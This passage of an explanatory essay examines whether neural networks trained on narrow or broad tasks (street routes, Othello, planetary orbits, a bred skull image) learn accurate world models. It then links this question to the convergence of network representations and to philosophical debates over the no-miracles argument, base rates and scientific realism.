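|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The map implied by the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain these features.

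The researchers also forced detours on the networks by replacing some of their turns with the least probable legal turn. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

The shortest-route network did badly partly because of the task it was trained on. Predicting shortest routes means giving a roundabout street a probability near zero even though the street exists, so the network can appear to lack legal continuations that are merely useless for its task. That task did not depend on most of the map. Predicting random walks did, and the network trained on them got much better results. It was also larger and had about 40 times as much data. But the network trained on routes with traffic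 was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network, yet it did no better overall than the latter. The kind of data therefore probably mattered more than the amount.

The Othello network trained on random games did better by the same measures than one trained on tournament games. It treated two sequences of moves that led to the same board as equivalent 98% of the time, while the tournament network almost never did. Random games cover far more of the legal positions. However, the tournament collection had only about 140,000 games, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

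The study also gave seating puzzles to language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues specified the full arrangement. But when it received two equivalent sets of clues, it usually accepted at least one of five further statements after one set and rejected it after the other. The test was strict, because a single disagreement counted as a failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have passed only about 37% of the time. A model could therefore score low and still have something like a coherent picture of the seating.

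### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Detours test a network on almost the same task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how networks adapt to new tasks. They took a trained network, trained it further on a few examples of a new task that depended only on the true state of the world, and examined how it generalised. If the network had learned the right states, it should have treated inputs with the same state alike.

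Their main example was a network with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and predicted the next positions almost perfectly, even in new systems. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas that would describe its predictions in five samples of solar systems and found five different ones, none of them close to Newton's. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover his law.

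This comparison favoured the program, because a planet's mass has very little effect on its orbit. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move, and the two effects cancel. Training on orbits therefore did almost nothing to make the network represent a planet's mass, although the force depends on it. But mass can't be the whole explanation, because the network also did badly on our own solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the force on it changes only with its position.

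The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network applied a different law to each sample. One makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which always lies between 0.54 and 1. Two others stay within the same range, and none of the three depends on distance. A search for formulas always returns one, even when there is little pattern to describe, as may have been the case here.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure is unclear and makes it the paper's central question. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

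Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks on a few of these labels, and checked how they labelled other games. One score measured how well a network gave the same label to games that reach the same board, and the other measured how well it told different boards apart. A perfect network would score 1 on both. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 and 0.62 after learning to predict Othello moves. An identical network that had not learned to predict moves scored 0.71 and 0.84.

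This can be consistent with the decoder that read 98% of squares correctly, because if its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right on only about a third of boards. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to report the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in a way that left the set of legal moves unchanged. In the labelling task, networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. They had grouped boards by what mattered for the next prediction, much as the frog with one need groups pools by their value for eggs.

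### The same picture from two networks

A network can behave perfectly and still be disorganised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The output of each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture.

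One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which of 15 images should have offspring. The other learned to copy that skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. The copy showed no such symmetry until its output layer, and changing any of its weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

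Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity through several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They considered whether the copy had an order that examining individual units would miss, so they also changed many weights at once in random directions. These changes still broke up the copy but produced orderly variations of the bred skull.

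They suspect that training towards a single fixed objective is largely responsible. This fits the argument from flexible goals, since the copy had only one picture to produce, while the bred network's ancestors had produced a series of different pictures as people on the site changed their aims whenever something interesting appeared. But the two methods differ in other ways. Picbreeder starts with tiny networks and adds units gradually, and people may simply have preferred pictures whose features varied in an orderly way. The comparison therefore can't show that changing goals produced the better organisation.

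It is uncertain whether large language models have the same fault. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. They acknowledge that such mistakes become rarer or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture might remain. The skull shows that this is possible, so correct answers can't be evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers have to examine the networks' internal workings to test it.

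### Whether networks converge

If broad training leads to accurate representations, networks with different designs and training data should develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that this is happening, and that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

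Huh and colleagues argue partly from what they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, a version of the argument from flexible goals. It holds that fewer representations are suitable for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer possible solutions and should become more alike. The logic is partly sound, because adding tasks cannot enlarge the set of suitable representations. But as with the frog's goals, a new task may require no new distinctions, and relabelling a suitable representation gives another that carries the same information but may have entirely different similarities between inputs. Huh and colleagues therefore also need their two other hypotheses, that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that training favours simple ones.

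They also describe what networks might converge on in an idealised world. Suppose that reeds appear in 10% of a frog's observations, larvae in 10%, and both together in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide only 1% of the time. The pointwise mutual information of two events,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

is log 5 in this case. Some networks learn by judging which observations occur close together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity between their internal representations of two observations equals this quantity plus a constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, networks trained on pictures and networks trained on captions will arrive at the same similarities.

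Real captions are less informative, since "a pond" fits countless photographs. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision networks. Even in the ideal case, though, the shared structure reflects only which things tend to occur together. It would be the same whether salt kills algae or algae alter the salinity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the inference that they converge to an underlying reality, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't the kind of thing a representation could converge to. Claiming only that the similarities approach these co-occurrence statistics avoids that objection, and researchers can test that claim.

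To measure agreement between two networks, Huh and colleagues list the items that each network represents as most similar to a given item, then calculate the share of items that appear on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks in a standard collection agreed more with each other. However, this measures the number of tasks the networks could do well after training, not the number they were trained on. The better networks may also have had more training data in common.

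Language networks also agreed more with vision networks as they got better at predicting text. The agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two networks' lists of an item's ten nearest neighbours shared fewer than two items on average. Unrelated lists of ten from the test's 1,024 items would share an average of about 0.1 items. The agreement is therefore far above chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it counts as strong or weak alignment.

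### Corrections for size

Larger networks can appear more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Some measures compare representations as a whole, and their scores rise with the number of internal variables even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

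Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the images many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If s is the original score and τ a level that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, for example.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language network's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed at about 0.85 for the overlap between lists of neighbours. The networks increasingly agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. The language networks came from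 older families, such as BLOOM and LLaMA, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in current systems.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions, because the local measure depended on which items were related while the global ones depended on numerical similarities. The paper separates the questions by connecting all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counting the links that two networks share. This agreement also remained after the correction for size and generally increased with the networks' capacity. It weakened as the lengths of the shared links had to match more closely.

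Much of their tree reflects local rather than global structure. The link from an item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, and such links make up at least half of it, so networks that agree on close neighbours will share many links even if they disagree on global structure. The length requirements were also strict. At the middle of their three illustrative settings, a shared link whose length differed by 1% between networks counted for only about 37% of its full value, and at the strictest it counted for almost nothing.

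Still, both re-tests suggest that networks agree more on which things are alike than on exact distances. In simulations by Berke and colleagues, percepts likewise kept neighbours together without preserving exact distances. However, networks can agree with each other without representing the world accurately, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests analysing representations through the tasks they are used for.

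### Which premise failed

The shortest-route network, the orbit network and the skull-copying network had narrow goals compared with the structure that researchers later looked for in them. They show that a network can perform one task excellently with only patchwork competence, which is consistent with the argument from flexible goals. They are evidence against a different claim, that accurate prediction of any kind must produce a general understanding of what lies behind the data.

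The argument also assumes that one representation serves all the goals and that the agent can't recover what it discards. Transformers don't fully meet the second assumption, because they can consult the whole list of moves again for each prediction and so don't need to carry a complete board from one move to the next. Recurrent networks do have to summarise the past. In a simple test by Vafa and colleagues in 2025, networks tracked a position among five places on a line. A recurrent network scored 0.78 for treating the same position alike and 0.92 for telling positions apart, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Recurrent networks showed no clear advantage in the Othello results, so this explanation is tentative. The first assumption can also fail, because training a network further for each new task lets its representation change with the goal.

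The random-walk network is a harder case for the argument, because its task depended on the whole street map. It learned to tell different states apart, but half the time it failed to recognise that two routes led to the same state. Perfect prediction would have required both abilities. However, the network had over a billion parameters, so it could keep its error rate small without consistently merging different routes to the same place.

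A defender of the argument could explain away any failure by saying the goals weren't varied enough. To avoid this, researchers need to work out in advance which distinctions the training tasks reward, as Vafa and colleagues did when they compared boards with the same legal moves. A cleaner test of variety would also change only the number of tasks and how much they differ, keeping network size and the amount of data fixed.

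## Success in many applications as evidence of truth

Researchers who train a network on simulated solar systems can compare what it has learned with the true masses and forces. Nobody can check a scientific theory this way, because scientists know about electrons and gravity only through their theories and measurements. They have to judge a theory by how well it works. Many philosophers think a theory that works in many unrelated applications is probably true or nearly true. Their reasoning resembles the argument from flexible goals, with applications in place of goals.

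The nineteenth-century philosopher and scientist William Whewell gave the name "consilience" to cases where a hypothesis introduced to explain one kind of fact turns out to explain another. In a passage quoted in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*, he included "a consilience of inductions from various classes of facts" among the marks of a true hypothesis. One of his examples was Newton's law of gravitation, which explains both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

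Perhaps the best-known case concerns atoms, whose existence some leading scientists still doubted in 1900. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. In *Les Atomes* (1913), the French physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen ways to determine it. These used the viscosity of gases, the jittering of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky, and the helium that radium gives off, among other things. The results lay between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. If molecules did not exist, it is hard to see why these methods would agree even to within a factor of ten. Several of the methods share assumptions about how grains move through a liquid, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unrelated methods, but the helium method does not depend on those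 assumptions.

Later philosophers extended this reasoning to science as a whole. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are usually at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1960s that if electrons did not exist, the success of theories about them would be a "cosmic coincidence". Hilary Putnam (1975) called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle," and this became known as the no-miracles argument. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, points out that a miracle has no explanation but a coincidence may have one, so realists have to show that a coincidence is unlikely.

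### How much each success adds

Suppose that a new theory has a 1% chance of being true. A true theory succeeds in every application, and a false one has a 5% chance of succeeding in any particular application. After k independent successes, the probability that the theory is true is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ᵏ).

This is about 17% after one success, 80% after two and 99% after three.

"Independent" means that if the theory is false, success in one application does not make success in another more likely. Suppose instead that all the applications share one source of error, such as a faulty instrument that favours the theory. A false theory that succeeds in the first application because of the fault will succeed in all the others too. The probability stays at 17% however many applications succeed.

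Even a small chance of a shared error limits how much success can show. If a false theory has a 1% chance of containing an error that makes it succeed in all applications of a certain kind, no number of those successes can raise the probability of truth above

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01),

or about 50%. One further success in an application where the error does not help would raise it to about 95%. The frog that perceived the white crust on salty pools, and not the salt itself, had a shared error of this sort.

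How scientists built the theory also matters. If they adjusted it until it fitted certain facts, it would fit them whether it was true or false, so the fit leaves the probability at 1%. Many realists therefore count only novel predictions as evidence. Under the definition Pizzochero adopts, a prediction is novel if scientists did not use the predicted fact to construct the theory, even if they already knew it.

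### The base-rate objection

One success raised the probability only to 17%, although a false theory would rarely have succeeded. Colin Howson (2000) objected that the no-miracles argument overlooks this and so commits the base-rate fallacy. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains the fallacy with a test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Similarly, if nearly all theories are false, most successful theories may be false too. Realists cannot simply assume that true theories are common, since their opponents deny it.

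Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann (2018) propose estimating the share of true theories in a field from how often its theories succeed. With the numbers in the example, a success rate of s implies that the share of true theories is (s − 0.05)/0.95. If 30% of theories succeed, about 26% are true, and a theory that succeeds has an 88% probability of being true. At a success rate of about 10%, a successful theory is already more likely true than false.

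That rate is difficult to measure. Magnus and Callender argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that nobody can count or fairly sample all the theories that scientists have considered. Florian Boge (2020) asks why the record of earlier theories should be evidence about a new one. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had been fairly successful, he says, that alone would be little reason to trust an untested forecaster. Nyström argues that Boge's objections fail. But the calculation also assumes the 5% figure. If false theories in the field succeeded 30% of the time, the same record would be consistent with none of the theories being true.

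Other realists deny that the objection applies. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the objection wrongly treats theories as random draws from a population. Devitt (2019), in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, says the no-miracles argument concerns only a restricted group of current theories. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, rejects a different defence, which appeals to cases where people can properly ignore base rates.

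The base rate matters much less for theories with several independent successes. Even if only one theory in 1,000 is true, the probability that a theory is true is 89% after three successes and 99% after four.

### Discarded theories and missing ones

Bas van Fraassen (1980) explained the success of current theories differently. Scientists discard unsuccessful theories, much as natural selection removes unfit organisms, so it is unsurprising that the remaining ones work. Jarrett Leplin (1997) replied that this explains why we have successful theories, but not why those theories succeed. Strict qualifying explains why Wimbledon finalists are so good, but each finalist wins matches because of technique and fitness. Past selection also does not explain why a theory succeeds in a new kind of test. A theory that passed its earlier tests by luck will probably fail the new one, unless the same luck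 applies to both.

Larry Laudan (1981) argued from the history of science that a theory's success does not show that it is true. Scientists once had considerable success with theories of phlogiston (a substance thought to be released by burning), caloric (a fluid thought to be heat) and the ether (a medium thought to carry light), but none of these things exists. Philosophers often conclude from such cases that today's theories will probably turn out to be false too.

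However, a list of successful but false theories does not show that success is a poor sign of truth. If scientists had proposed 1,000 theories and ten were true, about 50 of the false ones would succeed in a single application, given the 5% rate above. Historians could compile a long list of these even though the test had eliminated 95% of the false theories. Peter Lewis (2001) argued that the argument from history rests on the same base-rate fallacy, and Magnus and Callender argue that both sides commit it. Only about one false theory in 8,000 would succeed in three independent applications. The strongest counterexamples on Laudan's list are therefore the theories that worked in several unrelated areas.

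Pizzochero attributes the success of one false theory to luck. In 1900, Paul Drude described the electrons in a metal as a gas of small classical particles. His theory explained why all metals have nearly the same Lorenz number, which is the thermal conductivity divided by the electrical conductivity and the temperature. He had not used the conductivities to construct the theory, so the prediction was novel. The predicted Lorenz number is 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units, and measured values are typically around 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

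The Lorenz number depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity. According to the quantum theory that replaced Drude's, Drude's value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small and his value for the heat capacity was about 100 times too large, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Correcting only one of them would have made his prediction wrong by a factor of roughly 100, which shows that making a theory more accurate can make its predictions worse. This is good evidence that one novel success can be a coincidence. It is much weaker evidence that success in many areas can be, because the errors do not cancel when the theory is used to predict the heat capacity alone.

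Kyle Stanford (2006) argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories equally well. If so, scientists today are probably missing serious alternatives too. Any figure such as 5% is therefore hard to justify, because it has to cover all false theories, including those nobody has thought of. Realists can reply that each independent success also rules out some of these unknown rivals, since a rival must account for every success.

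But some rival theories make the same predictions about everything observable. Newton's mechanics works equally well whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant speed, so no number of successful applications could show which is true. If none of an agent's goals depend on absolute speed, the agent doesn't need to represent it, just as the frog doesn't need to represent the colour of the pebbles in its pool.

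### Fresnel's equations and structural realism

The ether theory of light remains a problem even for realists who count only novel predictions. Augustin Fresnel developed a theory of light as waves in an ether. Siméon Poisson, who opposed the theory, deduced from it that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which he considered absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

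Fresnel also derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. For one of the two polarisations of light, the height of the reflected wave as a share of the incoming wave's height is

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r),

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues inside the material, both measured from the perpendicular. When light hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the ratio is 0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of the energy. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory later gave the same equations, and they survived when physicists abandoned the ether.

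John Worrall used this case in 1989 to argue for structural realism, the view that a theory's success is evidence for the relations its equations describe, but not for the existence of the things it postulates. In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, he presents this view as combining the no-miracles argument with the lessons of history. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the standard model of cosmology, holding that the model succeeds because it captures real structure, even if its account of what exists is wrong.

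The argument from flexible goals supports a conclusion close to structural realism, since varied goals can require a representation to keep information or preserve order without determining its labels. But structural realism faces Newman's objection unless its defenders specify which relations they mean. Fresnel's equations are also an unusually favourable example because they survived unchanged, whereas Newton's survive only as approximations to Einstein's.

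Drude's theory is a harder case for structural realists. Physicists kept his formula for the Lorenz number and changed only the constant, but he made the electrons' speed depend on temperature and their heat capacity independent of it, when the reverse is true. Structural realists therefore still have to decide which of a theory's equations account for its success.

### Machine-learning models in science

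Philosophers now debate whether the no-miracles argument applies to machine-learning models, which scientists fit to data instead of deriving from a theory. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, its median error for the protein's main chain was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. Such accuracy would be hard to explain if nothing inside the network corresponded to how sequences determine shapes.

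Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, argue that predictive success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", internal structures that would be representations if they were also about something, as words and maps are. Their example is GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather. They had earlier made the argument for full representations and consider the new version more plausible because it claims less. They say only that it has whatever force the traditional no-miracles argument has. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to explanations of how networks work, as a reason to believe that the internal features those explanations mention are real.

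Others doubt that success requires such a correspondence. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares these networks to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful even though they are not similar to what they model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that networks can track real patterns but notes that they may also fit the data without approximating the regularities behind it. The network that predicted orbits well but forces badly may be an example.

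In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) object that networks hardly ever make novel predictions in the strict sense. They trained a small network on slides from the Radboud hospital in the Netherlands to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The network ranked a randomly chosen cancerous sample above a non-cancerous one 98% of the time on new slides from Radboud and 94% of the time on slides from the Canisius hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

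Pizzochero and Ratti do not count the network's successes on new Radboud slides as predictions, because training selected the network for patterns that those slides share with the old ones. A network that relied on Radboud's way of preparing slides would have done just as well, so these successes cannot show whether the network had learned about cancer. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success at Canisius is better evidence that it had.

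But they argue that even the Canisius successes depend mostly on patterns from training. They measured how far each Canisius sample was from its ten nearest training samples in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The median distance was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for mistakes. They found similarly low values for ESM-2, a much larger network trained on protein sequences. When it correctly filled in missing parts of proteins that entered a database about five years after its training data ended, the median distance was 0.17.

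They conclude that realists face a dilemma. If only novel predictions count, networks have almost no successes that need explaining. If success on unfamiliar data also counts, training explains that success, so it would not be a miracle even if the network had no accurate representation.

The distance measure is weak support for this conclusion. A network that had learned exactly what distinguishes cancer would have low scores, because it would represent cancerous samples from every hospital in nearly the same way. The appeal to training also resembles van Fraassen's explanation, and Leplin's reply applies to it. Training explains how researchers obtained a network that works, but the network works at Canisius because it responds to something the samples from both hospitals have in common. That might still be a shortcut, for example if the pathologists who labelled the slides made the same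 kind of mistake at both hospitals.

Pizzochero and Ratti consider the objection that, by their standard, Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight might also seem to depend on patterns in earlier data. They reply that he chose his theory partly because of physical principles that did not come from those data, whereas the constraints on networks are generic. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, likewise argue that researchers build such models mostly without theories of the subject. But AlphaFold 2's design includes geometric rules that any possible protein must obey, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes networks whose representations are consistent with physical geometry. Networks and theories therefore differ partly in degree.

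The number of correct answers can also make a network's success look broader than it is. AlphaFold 2 has made accurate predictions for many proteins, but scientists trained it on structures they had already determined and test it on others determined in similar ways. If some proteins are easier to study than others, both the training data and the tests may favor those proteins. Even a perfect record would support only a claim about which sequences have which shapes, because a network could predict every shape correctly without representing how proteins fold.

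### A sample of successes and a specified set of goals

The theorem by Richens and colleagues also infers accuracy from success, but it does not need a prior probability, because it assumes that the agent stays within its allowed failure rate on every goal in a specified set. An agent whose choices imply a badly wrong model cannot meet that condition by luck, because it would fail too often on at least one of those goals. The argument from science starts from the successes that scientists happen to have had, so it needs an estimate of how often a false theory would have had the same successes.

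But an observer can seldom check an agent on every goal. In the earlier environment with eleven states and three actions, bets on 50 tries for each of the 363 transitions amount to about 18,000 goals. If the agent chooses well on 100 of these picked at random, the observer can be 95% confident that it chooses badly on no more than about 3% of all the goals, which could still be more than 500. The observer therefore cannot apply the theorem on this evidence alone and has to reason from a sample, as scientists do.

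People tend to apply a theory where they expect it to work, so scientists' successes are not even a random sample. Scientists can partly make up for this by choosing applications in which a known rival or a suspected shortcut would fail, as Pizzochero and Ratti did with the slides from Canisius. But they cannot design such a test for an error that nobody has thought of.
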